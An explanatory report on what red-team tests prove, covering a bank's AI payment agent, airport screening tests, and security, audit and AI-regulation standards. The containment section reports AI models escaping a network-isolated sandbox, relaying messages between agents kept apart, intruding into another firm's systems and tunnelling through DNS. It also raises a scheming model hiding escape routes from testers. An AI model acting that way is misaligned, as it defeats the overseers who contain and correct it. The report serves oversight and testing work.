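The bank's repaired approval rule applies once payments to one supplier exceed £10,000 in thirty days. A tester checking the rule's boundaries would request £10,000 and then £10,000.01, split a larger sum across the thirtieth and thirty-first days, bill in euros, and register one supplier under two names. SC Media recommends testing every policy rule, as well as chains of actions, since an agent can exceed its permissions through a series of steps that are each allowed.

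The bank's original rule would have passed a boundary test, because no single payment above £10,000 went out unapproved. Someone had to try stealing £60,000 to discover that its boundary was in the wrong place. An attempted theft can also fail even when the approval control doesn't work, for example if a forged invoice for £60,000 goes through without approval but the payment bounces because the team mistyped the account number. SC Media is therefore right that most organisations need both kinds of test.

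However, it puts too much weight on a passed boundary test by treating it as confirmation that the control works. A few tests on each side of the boundary may be enough for payment software, but one passed test is very weak evidence about a filter that runs on a language model. Such a filter also has no sharp boundary to test, because even "Please pay by Friday" is an instruction. The bank must first decide which instructions the filter should block.

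### Containment tests and a halt order

In July 2026, OpenAI models, chiefly an unreleased research model, escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they got out through an internal service that supplies software components. They also used this service to pass messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company.

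In November, OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, research models now work inside three barriers. A sandbox limits their permissions, a virtual machine separates each job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them or reach the internet.

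Models are well suited to testing containment controls because they can attack day and night, success is fairly easy to define, and the attackers improve along with the models that OpenAI needs to contain. But a test that finds no way out is reassuring only if the attackers really tried, and a scheming model would have a reason to hide a way out that it might want to use later.

On 20 September a training agent working on a search task found another way out. It exploited a badly configured part of the system that translates internet names into addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and it added blocks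 in two independent layers. This was a real failure rather than an exercise, and it gave evidence about three controls, showing that the barrier failed, detection was quick and the response was slow.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a faster way to stop research jobs, using a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. Monitoring sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs that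 Control Room covers. These include all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, but OpenAI's services for customers have separate shutdown arrangements.

A drill could test both promises. Someone could order a halt without warning and time it, then switch Control Room off and see whether the models stop. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to decide to act. In September, more than two hours passed between the start of the investigation and the end of the job. If staff spent most of that time deciding, a faster halt would have saved little time.

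eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule that limits the time for deciding. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the flagged process must stop. OpenAI had announced this in August, a month before the job that ran for two and a half hours. The rule may not yet have applied to that job. To find out whether it works now, OpenAI could plant a realistic alert and see what staff do when they don't know that it is a drill.

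Neither the models' attacks nor a halt drill tests the company's decisions about how much risk to accept. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A model's failure to escape from a sandbox provides no evidence about whether the leaders were right to reject a recommendation.

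### People under simulated attack

American airports have a long public record of simulated attacks, in which undercover testers try to carry weapons or fake bombs past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that in 2015 the screeners failed 67 of 70 tests (96%), a figure that ABC News had revealed and officials confirmed to CNN. If the 70 tests were a fair sample, the checkpoints were unlikely to be catching more than about 12% of such items.

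The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) ran the tests but has not officially published that figure. According to the public summary of DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015), the number of tests and their results are classified or otherwise restricted. Press accounts also conflict with the official one. CBS 58 refers to dozens of airports, but the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress there were eight.

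In that testimony, *TSA* (Roth, 2015), Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent at every airport. The auditors blamed technology, procedures and human error, and found "layers of security simply missing". They set out to test the checkpoint as a whole, so the 96% does not measure how often screeners made mistakes, since in some tests the scanner may not have shown anything for them to notice.

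One objection to such tests is that the testers know too much. ABC News quotes John Pistole, who ran the TSA until 2014, telling lawmakers that the testers in earlier tests knew the agency's protocols exactly and could hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not. But Roth said the testers in 2015 were auditors with no special knowledge or training. That makes their success more worrying, since a real attacker could presumably do at least as well.

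A test can also make screeners look better than they are. Defense Daily reports that TSA staff were once sent a network message describing two undercover testers and their altered boarding passes. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes, but never told the inspector general that the tests had been compromised. A screener who caught those testers might only have been acting on the tip.

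In *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the TSA's own undercover tests. One of the two offices that ran them chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement rather than the TSA's assessment of likely threats. GAO also compared detection rates when airport staff and headquarters staff ran the same tests, using about 12,000 tests from 2017 and 3,600 from 2018, and concluded that that office could not ensure the quality of its results. The bank could make a similar comparison. If outsiders get forged invoices approved far more often than colleagues do, the approvers may recognise their colleagues' attempts, or someone may be warning them.

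The 96% figure is not a sound basis for estimating how often the bank's approver would miss a fraud. Airport screeners handle a constant stream of passengers and almost never meet a real bomb, while an approver can take an hour over an invoice and phone the supplier. The airport tests also began at the checkpoint, so they left out the intelligence work that, as Roth noted, had stopped bomb plots in 2006 and 2010. Roth rejected any suggestion that the tests misrepresented aviation security as a whole, but checkpoint tests at eight airports are too narrow to support that position. The tests do show that a control can fail most of the time even when its trained operators know exactly what they are looking for. Employing approvers is therefore not enough, and the bank needs evidence that they catch fraud.

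### A failed control or a failed programme?

A single breach may be an exception that the bank allowed for when it set its limits. Judging the governance programme requires knowing whether managers were already aware of the weakness, what they did about it and whether the repair worked.

The TSA's record on these questions looks worse than it does from the 67 failures alone. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the results did not surprise the agency, because its own tests had shown much the same. Roth also reported that undercover tests of checked baggage in 2014 had found no improvement since 2009, although the agency had spent over $550 million in the meantime. The TSA had no process for working out why its equipment failed tests, so it had little way of knowing what to repair.

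In later tests, DHS OIG (2017) again found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures at checkpoints, and DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) found weaknesses in the same three areas in baggage screening. DHS OIG (2019) counted 24 reports and 136 recommendations to the TSA since 2014, and still described the problems as persistent.

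GAO learned part of the reason from files and interviews with officials. In 2015, the TSA had set up a process for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole agency. Its inspectors submitted nine weaknesses found through undercover tests, but the agency had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018. In some cases it took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. The process had no deadlines, though GAO later reported that the department had added some.

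In a more recent case, the failure came after the test, when the red team's warning did not reach the people who could act on it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that undercover tests had raised concerns about airport screening, including whether the scanners could handle a new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. The Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November 2025. A response was due within 90 days, but none had arrived by March 2026. The department's former secretary had told lawmakers under oath that it had carried out every recommendation, but the inspector general said nobody had sent any evidence of this.

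Repeated failures are good evidence against a programme only if they involve the same weakness. The public summaries of the airport tests are too vague to show whether they did. "Weaknesses in screener performance" could refer to different problems in 2017 and 2022, and the testers may have improved. Whether OpenAI's two escapes involved the same weakness depends on how broadly it is defined. The faulty configuration behind the September escape was different from the route the models used in July, but both times a model reached the internet through a supporting service inside a supposedly closed environment.

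When the bank reports a repair, it can avoid some of this argument by writing down exactly which attacks the repair should stop. The red team then repeats the original attack and tries close variants. If the original still works, the repair failed or never happened, and the bank should ask who reported it as complete. If only the variants work, someone made the repair but defined the problem too narrowly.

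### Processes and duties that nobody attacks

A red team can partly test escalation by tracking its own findings. For example, it could report a serious weakness to the payments team and record when each more senior person hears of it. If the report never gets past a middle manager, escalation has failed, and the board could not have noticed this from its own papers. However, staff may handle a red team's report more carefully than a junior colleague's concern, so a prompt response does not show that ordinary warnings reach senior people.

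Risk acceptance is harder to test. Suppose the board reads the report and decides to tolerate fraud losses of £60,000 a year because hiring more approvers would cost £200,000. The red team may think this unwise, but it has not found a breach. The exercise can show whether the directors received accurate information, but not whether they weighed it well.

Other duties can be breached without anyone attacking the system. For example, the agent might hold up invoices from small foreign suppliers more often than equally sound invoices from large British ones. The bank would discover this by comparing how often the agent delays each group, and a red team trying to steal money would probably never notice. Similarly, a red team can test only part of the duty to keep good records, such as whether an employee could secretly alter last month's approvals. If the attempt succeeds, the bank can no longer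 fully trust the records, although they may all be accurate. The records may also be incomplete even if the attempt fails, because staff may have forgotten to write things down.

### Red-teaming from inception to retirement

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want red-teaming to include these processes and duties as well. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that the practice began as a critical-thinking exercise to challenge a plan's assumptions, and that AI companies have reduced it to a search for flaws in finished models. The researchers want it to cover the whole organisation, including its incentives and governance, at seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The team would include lawyers, ethicists and managers as well as engineers.

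At inception, such a team would ask whether the bank needs an AI agent to pay its invoices. During maintenance, it might ask whether false alarms have taught staff to ignore the monitoring, and at retirement it would look for copies of old invoices left in backups. Asking questions early can also be much cheaper than attacking the system later. Anyone reading a draft of the bank's first approval rule could have asked what happens if a supplier splits an invoice. The bank could then have found the gap without needing specialists to steal £60,000.

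But criticism produces a different kind of evidence. A lawyer who points out that an approver might overlook a forged invoice gives the bank a reason to worry, whereas a tester who gets one approved shows that it can happen. The wider definition also changes the meaning of the claim that only red-teaming can assure a control. A sceptical boardroom discussion might count as red-teaming if any organised criticism does, but not under the definition that Sinha and colleagues prefer, which requires imitating an adversary.

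Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming a small part of a larger set of tools, and recommend pairing it with ordinary testing and continued monitoring. They propose a framework but did not test whether organisations that adopt it have fewer failures. They acknowledge that the framework would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI systems, whose behaviour is less predictable and depends more on the people around them.

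## How do security and audit standards treat red-team evidence?

After the bank's red team finishes, a customer, an auditor or a regulator may ask for the results. None of them saw the attack, so they need rules about what the results can prove. Established schemes provide different rules. Some count a failed attack as evidence that a product is secure, some check only that a test took place, and some deliberately give no verdict on whether the attack succeeded.

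### Resistance up to a stated grade

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) is a manual for laboratories that evaluate the security of IT products, such as smart cards and operating systems, under an international standard. The developer states what the product protects and in what environment, and the laboratory checks that claim. Suppose the firm that sells the bank its input filter wants the filter certified under this standard.

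The evaluators first confirm that they have the version and settings the developer described. They then search public sources for known weaknesses in similar products. At every level except the lowest, they also read the design documents to find weaknesses nobody has published. They look for ways to bypass the filter, tamper with it, attack it directly, learn secrets by monitoring it, or exploit mistakes in how customers set it up. They write a test for each suspected weakness in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it. They then run these tests against the filter and improvise others as they learn more.

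The developer chooses one of five levels, which determines how hard the evaluators search and how strong an attacker the product has to resist.

| Level | How evaluators search for weaknesses | Attackers the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public sources | Basic |
| 2 | Public sources and an unstructured look at the design | Basic |
| 3 | The same, with a focus on parts of the design that look risky, and academic research | Enhanced-Basic |
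| 4 | A planned, methodical search of all the design evidence | Moderate |
| 5 | A planned, methodical search of all the design evidence | High |

Even at level 1, a product can normally pass the attack stage only if the evaluators have also approved its specification and user manual. A laboratory could not certify the filter solely because a month of attacks on it had failed.

### Scoring an attack

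The grades in the last column measure attack potential, which is the effort an attack needs. Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and exploit it | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the limit rises month by month from two to six; 19 for anything longer |
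| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 points needs Basic attack potential. A score of 10 to 13 needs Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

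Suppose an evaluator finds a hidden instruction that gets past the filter. Finding and using it took five weeks (7 points) and required someone who knows this type of product well without being an expert (3). That person relied on a technical guide that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), needed a few hours' access to a working filter (1), and used an ordinary laptop (0). The total is 14, so the attack needs Moderate potential and the filter fails at levels 4 and 5.

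At level 3, however, the filter passes, because it only has to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers. The evaluators report the successful attack as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that attackers of the assumed grade cannot exploit in the stated environment. A customer can therefore conclude from the certificate only that nobody found a way through that scored below 14 points.

This grade is more informative than a statement that the attacks failed, because it includes a threat model. But it can change even if the filter stays the same. If someone leaks the technical guide, the same attack scores 11 and the filter no longer qualifies for level 3. If someone publishes a working script, a layman can run it in an afternoon, so the score falls to 1 and the filter fails at every level.

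The product's environment matters just as much. If the bank's monitoring locks a sender out before an attack can finish, the window of opportunity is "none" and the attack no longer counts against the filter. The certificate then depends on a lockout that the customer must provide. When a developer combines two certified products, evaluators therefore re-examine the residual vulnerabilities of each, because one product may be safe only when a particular service is off and the other may need it on.

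Common Criteria states that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to choose values between those listed. Small differences can change the result. If the evaluator had found the hidden instruction in four weeks instead of five, the attack would have scored 11. Evaluators also often estimate the effort a full attack would take instead of carrying it out. Adding up points does not account for the possibility that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may be easier to exploit together.

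The basic model leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely chance events, although evaluators may adjust a rating to allow for them. This omission matters particularly for AI, because a hidden instruction that works against a language model once in a thousand attempts is such an attack, and the points provide no clear way to grade it.

The method is also hard to apply outside the laboratory. Knowles and colleagues note that it requires a lot of information about the target and suits a fixed product better than a live system that keeps changing. Such an evaluation could cover the filter, but it would include the tired approver and the board only as assumptions about the filter's surroundings.

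### One control in a large catalogue

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers people and processes as well as products. Its Special Publication 800-53 lists more than a thousand controls and control refinements from which US federal agencies choose. A companion volume, 800-53A, describes three methods for assessing them. Assessors can examine documents, settings and records; interview staff; or test something by operating it under set conditions and comparing the outcome with what should happen. They also choose how deep to go and how many cases to cover.

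A test in this sense doesn't have to be an attack. At the bank, an assessor could examine the written approval rule, ask an approver what they look for in an invoice, and enter a payment of £10,001 to see whether the software holds it. All three provide legitimate evidence, and NIST lets the assessor choose a combination that fits the control and the stakes.

Penetration testing is a separate control in NIST's catalogue, CA-8. NIST's standard selections include it only for systems where a failure would do severe harm, and they make red-team exercises optional. An assessor of CA-8 checks whether the organisation runs penetration tests as often as it has committed to, and on the systems it has committed to test, so the organisation can satisfy the control even if the testers break in every time.

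A break-in can count against the control that should have prevented it. If testers got in through an old account that nobody had closed, the assessor can mark the control on managing accounts as "other than satisfied". The organisation then adds the weakness to its list of planned repairs, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The attack informs that decision, but the official may still accept the risk of a system that testers have broken into, or reject the risk of one that they have not.

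### Management systems and card payments

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the processes an organisation uses to identify risks to its information, choose controls and improve them. Independent auditors certify that the management system meets the standard, not that any particular control would stop an attacker.

An organisation may also earn certification without hiring a red team. Knowles and colleagues explain that organisations adopt or omit the standard's listed controls according to their own risk assessment. In the 2013 edition, penetration testing came under only one control, technical compliance review. Some customers were stricter. For instance, a British government scheme for telecommunications was based on the standard but made the review compulsory. The 2022 edition reorganised the list and moved this material into broader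 controls, but organisations still select controls by risk.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) gives organisations that handle card payments much less choice, since they can be fined for ignoring it. Version 3, which Knowles and colleagues describe, required vulnerability scans every quarter and a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change. The current version 4 keeps the yearly test and also requires organisations to fix exploitable weaknesses according to the risk they pose, then test again to confirm the fixes.

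PCI DSS sets a pass mark for the scans but not for the penetration test. A company fails its external scan if the scanner finds a weakness that scores 4.0 or more on a common ten-point severity scale. But if penetration testers steal card numbers in March, and the company fixes the weakness and passes a retest in April, an assessor can still report that it meets the requirement. This is a sensible way to encourage repairs, but a customer who is told only that the company complies with PCI DSS won't know that the testers stole card numbers.

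The standard also set stricter requirements for scanning firms than for penetration testers. Under version 3, scanning firms had to prove their competence every year in a trial on the card industry's own systems. Penetration testers needed no particular certificate, so the assessor had to judge whether their work was good enough.

### Financial tests without a pass mark

A pass mark can tempt an organisation to arrange an easy test. *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr) describes a British scheme in which public bodies had to be tested before joining a shared government network. Several clients believed that other public bodies narrowed the scope so that testers would find less, and two testing firms had heard the same. These accounts are hearsay, but the incentive is clear. One client said that a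 broad test would save money because it could also cover systems outside the scheme, but that the punitive rules discouraged it.

Financial regulators have avoided setting pass marks for their most demanding tests. British regulators have used CBEST since 2014 to test how well important financial firms withstand realistic cyber attacks. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* says it is "not a pass/fail test". An assessment usually takes nine to 12 months, including about 14 weeks to plan, carry out and review the attack. The regulator identifies the most important business services, and the firm proposes which of their supporting systems the testers should target.

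After the attack, the testers interview the firm's defenders and score how well the firm detects and responds to attacks. They then meet with the firm and the regulator to describe how far they got in each scenario. They also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources, since real attackers are not bound by the test's schedule. Although this is only an opinion, it addresses one of the main weaknesses of a clean result, which is that the testers may have run out of time or resources.

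CBEST ends with a repair plan. The firm writes it, the regulator comments on it, and the regulator's staff follow its progress for six to 12 months or longer. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator uses the results to form its own view of the firm's security. The regulator can also draw on everything else it knows about the firm, information that an outside customer does not have.

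Firms can still be tempted to cheat on a test that has no pass mark, because they want to look good to their regulator. The Bank of England asks testers to report a firm that leaves vulnerable systems out of scope, warns its defenders about the test, alters the final report or presses for a favourable one. It also asks firms to report testers who manipulate the results.

In the European Union, TIBER-EU also has no pass mark, and its attestation confirms that the test followed the rules. The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) also lists:

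- the start and end dates, and the number of days of active attack;
- the critical functions in scope, and any that the testers did not get to;
- any other firms or suppliers involved;
- any testers who fell short of the usual requirements;
- the documents the authority read, among them the attackers' report, the defenders' report and the repair plan.

The attestation template has no space for the test's outcome. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) puts that in a separate summary, which covers whether the testers captured their flags and whether the defenders detected the attack. A bank that lost every flag could therefore have the same attestation as one that lost none, apart from the names and dates.

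The attestation is still useful to an informed reader because it gives evidence of the test's scope and the effort behind it, and how much a clean result means depends on both. A customer who wants to know what happened in the test has to ask the bank for the summary, which the bank may reasonably refuse to share because it describes how to break in.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests mandatory for some firms. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) reports that significant banks must undergo one at least every three years, and that the ECB has adopted TIBER-EU for these tests. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). Its article on attestations, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Attestation* (2025), refers to an annex with a fixed list of contents.

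The ECB provides a second template for these tests. It certifies that the test met the requirements of both DORA and TIBER-EU, and states whether the firm used its own staff as testers. It gives no more information about the outcome than the ordinary version does. A bank can therefore meet its legal duty to be tested even if the testers capture every flag, though it must then plan repairs.

One aim of the common rules is for authorities in different countries to recognise each other's tests, so that a bank operating in five countries does not need five tests. An authority using the attestation to decide whether to order another test mainly needs to know that the last one was done properly. The attestation is misleading only if the bank presents it to customers as proof that its defences held.

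### What auditors mean by assurance

Accountants who give assurance about something other than past financial results often follow ISAE 3000, an international standard. They measure a subject, such as the bank's approval control, against stated criteria and publish a conclusion. The standard allows two levels of assurance, which differ in how much work the accountant does and how the accountant words the conclusion.

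For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the approval control operated effectively from January to June." For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the control did not operate effectively." Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage, and even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee.

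An accountant can use the negative form only after planning the work around stated criteria and doing enough of it to give readers a meaningful degree of confidence. A red team that found no way through the filter in three days could also say that nothing had come to its attention, even if its work met neither requirement. Its report could be part of the evidence for a limited-assurance conclusion if the accountant is satisfied that the testers were competent and independent enough.

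In a SOC 2 report, a type of report used in America, an auditor gives reasonable assurance about a service company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, related matters such as privacy. The supplier of the bank's language model might well have one. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months.

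The SOC 2 criteria list penetration testing as one way managers might check their own controls, but do not require it. If an attack succeeds, the auditor has to work out which control failed, how serious the failure was, and whether another control made up for it. The auditor may describe the failure in the report and still conclude that the company met the criteria, so someone who reads only the opinion can miss the breach.

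### Why auditors read records as well

An auditor reporting on a six-month period needs evidence from the whole period, but a red-team attack covers only part of it. Suppose the bank made 1,200 payments above £10,000 between January and June, and the red team submitted a few forged ones in March. The auditor picks 40 of the 1,200 at random and finds a recorded approval for each. The formula used earlier for blocked messages gives a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the share of payments without a recorded approval.

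That is fairly weak evidence on its own. If 12 of the 1,200 payments had gone out unapproved, the auditor would have had about a two in three chance of missing them all. But every payment in the six months had the same chance of selection, so the result applies to the whole period. The red team chose when to test, so if it got three of five forged invoices approved on busy Fridays, that would not show that the control fails 60% of the time.

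Records can also support a stronger conclusion than an attack can. If the payment software logs every approval, a computer can check all 1,200 payments in minutes. If the log is complete and unaltered, this check establishes whether any payment was missing an approval, which no number of attacks could do.

Evaluators of IT products reason about samples in much the same way. Common Criteria permits sampling when the evidence is fairly uniform, for instance because it comes from a well-defined process. A sample without errors gives some confidence in the rest of the evidence, but any errors cast doubt on all of it, and correcting only the errors found may not be enough. Common Criteria also recommends larger samples for checking that a product works correctly than for checking that staff follow a process.

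However, an approver who clicks through 200 requests without reading them still leaves a perfect set of records. An auditor could repeat the approver's check on the 40 payments by comparing each invoice with the supplier's details. If no fraudulent invoices arrived in those six months, all 40 will be sound, and a careless approver will look as good as a careful one. Sending both a forged invoice would reveal the difference. The auditor therefore needs the records to confirm that approvals took place throughout the period, and the forged invoice to test whether the approver would catch fraud.

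### An objection from the standards world

Auditors have had little help in combining penetration tests with ISO/IEC 27001 audits. The paper by Knowles and colleagues that reported public bodies narrowing their tests was a 2015 joint project of Lancaster University and BSI, the British standards body, and the first account of their 54 interviews. Sellers, buyers and coordinating bodies all said the link between the tests and the audits was poorly documented. When a test came up in an audit, the auditor often only confirmed that it had happened and did not use the findings to judge the controls.

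At the bank, a forged invoice that reaches a busy approver and then goes unnoticed for a week is evidence about email security, staff training, the approval rule and the monitoring. An auditor who filed the episode under "technical compliance review" would connect it with none of these and waste most of what the red team learned. Knowles and colleagues wanted BSI or a similar body to map test activities to the relevant controls, and then to write guidance for auditors on using the results.

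Most interviewees who heard these ideas liked them, but one who worked closely with the standards did not. They said ISO/IEC 27001 is about knowing where an organisation is insecure and planning to improve, not about security itself, and asked, "Why is penetration testing better than auditing security records?" Knowles and colleagues replied that an organisation has to identify a risk before it can manage it. Other interviewees valued attacks because they show whether a control works.

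The reply is only partly convincing, since reading records also identifies risks. The objection is a good one for a certificate about a management system, because five years of risk reviews, repairs and follow-up checks are better evidence of whether the bank learns from its mistakes than one break-in is. The objection is much weaker if the reader of the certificate wants to know whether the filter stops hidden instructions, because a log of blocked messages leaves out the instructions the filter failed to recognise.

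The interviews record opinions, so they cannot settle the question. Of the 54 people interviewed, 32 worked for firms that sell tests, and BSI publishes the kind of standard that the paper recommends. Nobody compared audits that used attack findings with audits that did not, to see which caught more failing controls. The complaint about guidance may also be less true today, because ISO replaced the audit guidance in question in 2019 and the main standard in 2022.

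Better guidance would not help much if test reports leave out what an auditor needs. Only seven of the 32 sellers said they included any root-cause analysis. Without it, an auditor may learn that a forged invoice got through but not whether the rule or the approver was at fault. Clients also complained that sellers scored the severity of weaknesses differently, which made it hard to tell whether security had improved since the previous test.

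### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Role of the attack test | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A required stage, alongside review of the design and manuals | This version resists attackers up to a stated grade in stated surroundings; harder attacks may succeed |
| NIST SP 800-53 and 800-53A | One control in the catalogue, and a source of evidence about others | Each control is satisfied or not; an official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
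| ISO/IEC 27001 | Optional evidence, depending on the organisation's risk assessment | The management system meets the standard |
| PCI DSS | Compulsory every year and after significant changes, with repair and retest | The organisation meets the requirements, even if the first test broke in |
| CBEST | The core of the assessment, with no pass mark | The regulator forms its own view and supervises repairs |
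| TIBER-EU | The core of the exercise, with no pass mark | The test followed the framework |
| DORA | A legal duty for some financial firms, with no pass mark | The test met the legal requirements |
| ISAE 3000 | Evidence the accountant may use | Reasonable assurance: the subject meets the criteria. Limited assurance: nothing found to suggest that it does not |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Optional evidence, alongside samples of records | Controls were suitably designed and worked over the period, with any exceptions listed |

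## How do AI laws, standards and auditors treat it?

The company that supplies the bank's language model may be legally required to test it with simulated attacks. The European Union's AI Act requires this of providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025.

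The bank has no such duty under this article because it only uses the model. The required test covers the model but not the controls around it, so the supplier could comply fully even while the bank's approver accepts forged invoices without checking them.

Anyone relying on a rule like this needs to know whether it requires an attack, who carries out the attack, what counts as passing, and whether the resulting document describes the testing process or its outcome. Article 55 settles only the first question. It sets no maximum attack success rate and does not lead to a certificate. A provider can show compliance by following a European harmonised standard or an approved code of practice. Under *Article 55*, a provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission.

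Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission's AI Office could enforce these rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

### The EU's code of practice

Most of the detail is in the approved code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies may choose to sign. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chairs say in a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they wrote the chapter for about five to 15 companies.

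Red-teaming first appears in the chapter as one of several example methods, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. A later appendix requires adversarial testing if the decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, such as a filter. The provider must then try to defeat the safeguard, for example with jailbreaks or by retraining the model to remove it. The more the decision depends on the safeguard, the broader and deeper the test must be. A provider that relies on a filter to stop its model from helping a poisoner must therefore test the filter more thoroughly than a provider whose model has too little knowledge of chemistry to help.

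The chapter also covers, at least partly, each of the five premises the bank needed to draw any conclusion from a clean result.

| Premise | What the Code asks of the provider |
|---|---|
| The attacks covered the threat model | Write scenarios for each systemic risk, and include open-ended testing that looks for the unexpected |
| The team matched a real attacker | Be at least as good as the relevant criminals at getting the model to show what it can do |
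| The scoring would have noticed a breach | Check results for software bugs and for refusals that make the model look less capable than it is |
| The tested system is the one in use | Test with the tools and surrounding software that users are likely to have |
| The system did not behave differently under test | Use techniques that reduce the risk of the model deceiving its testers |

Most of these demands use words such as "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art", so two providers can reasonably disagree about how much testing they must do. The numbers the chapter does give are modest. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations, a third of the twelve weeks the ECB requires for a test attack on a bank. The 20 days also include designing the evaluation, fixing its faults and analysing the results.

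The provider's own staff do some of the testing, but the provider must normally also bring in qualified independent evaluators before release. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes outsiders who check whether a developer's assessment supports its conclusions from outsiders who apply independent methods. Under the Code, evaluators conduct evaluations themselves, so reading the developer's report and agreeing with it would not be enough.

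Under one of the two exceptions, a provider may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European think tank interface argued for almost exactly this exception and no other, and wanted the EU to accredit evaluators.

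The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin, on lightweight capability tests. The provider must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference, in safeguards for example, that would materially raise the risk. This spares a company from needlessly repeating the assessment when it releases a slightly smaller version of an old model. But the provider may know of no difference because nobody has attacked the new version, and finding unknown differences is one of the main reasons to hire outsiders. The comparison model need not have gone through the full process. It can also qualify if it was on the market before July 2025 and the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unacceptably risky.

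After release, providers must also give independent evaluators free access to the model and to its version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception applies. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days only in exceptional cases.

### A pass mark the provider writes

The Code requires each provider to set its own pass criteria. The provider must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must also explain why staying within these criteria keeps the risk acceptable. If the model fails them, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw it, and must add safeguards and assess it again. These consequences are stricter than any in CBEST or TIBER-EU, where a bank whose testers capture every flag must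 give its regulator a repair plan.

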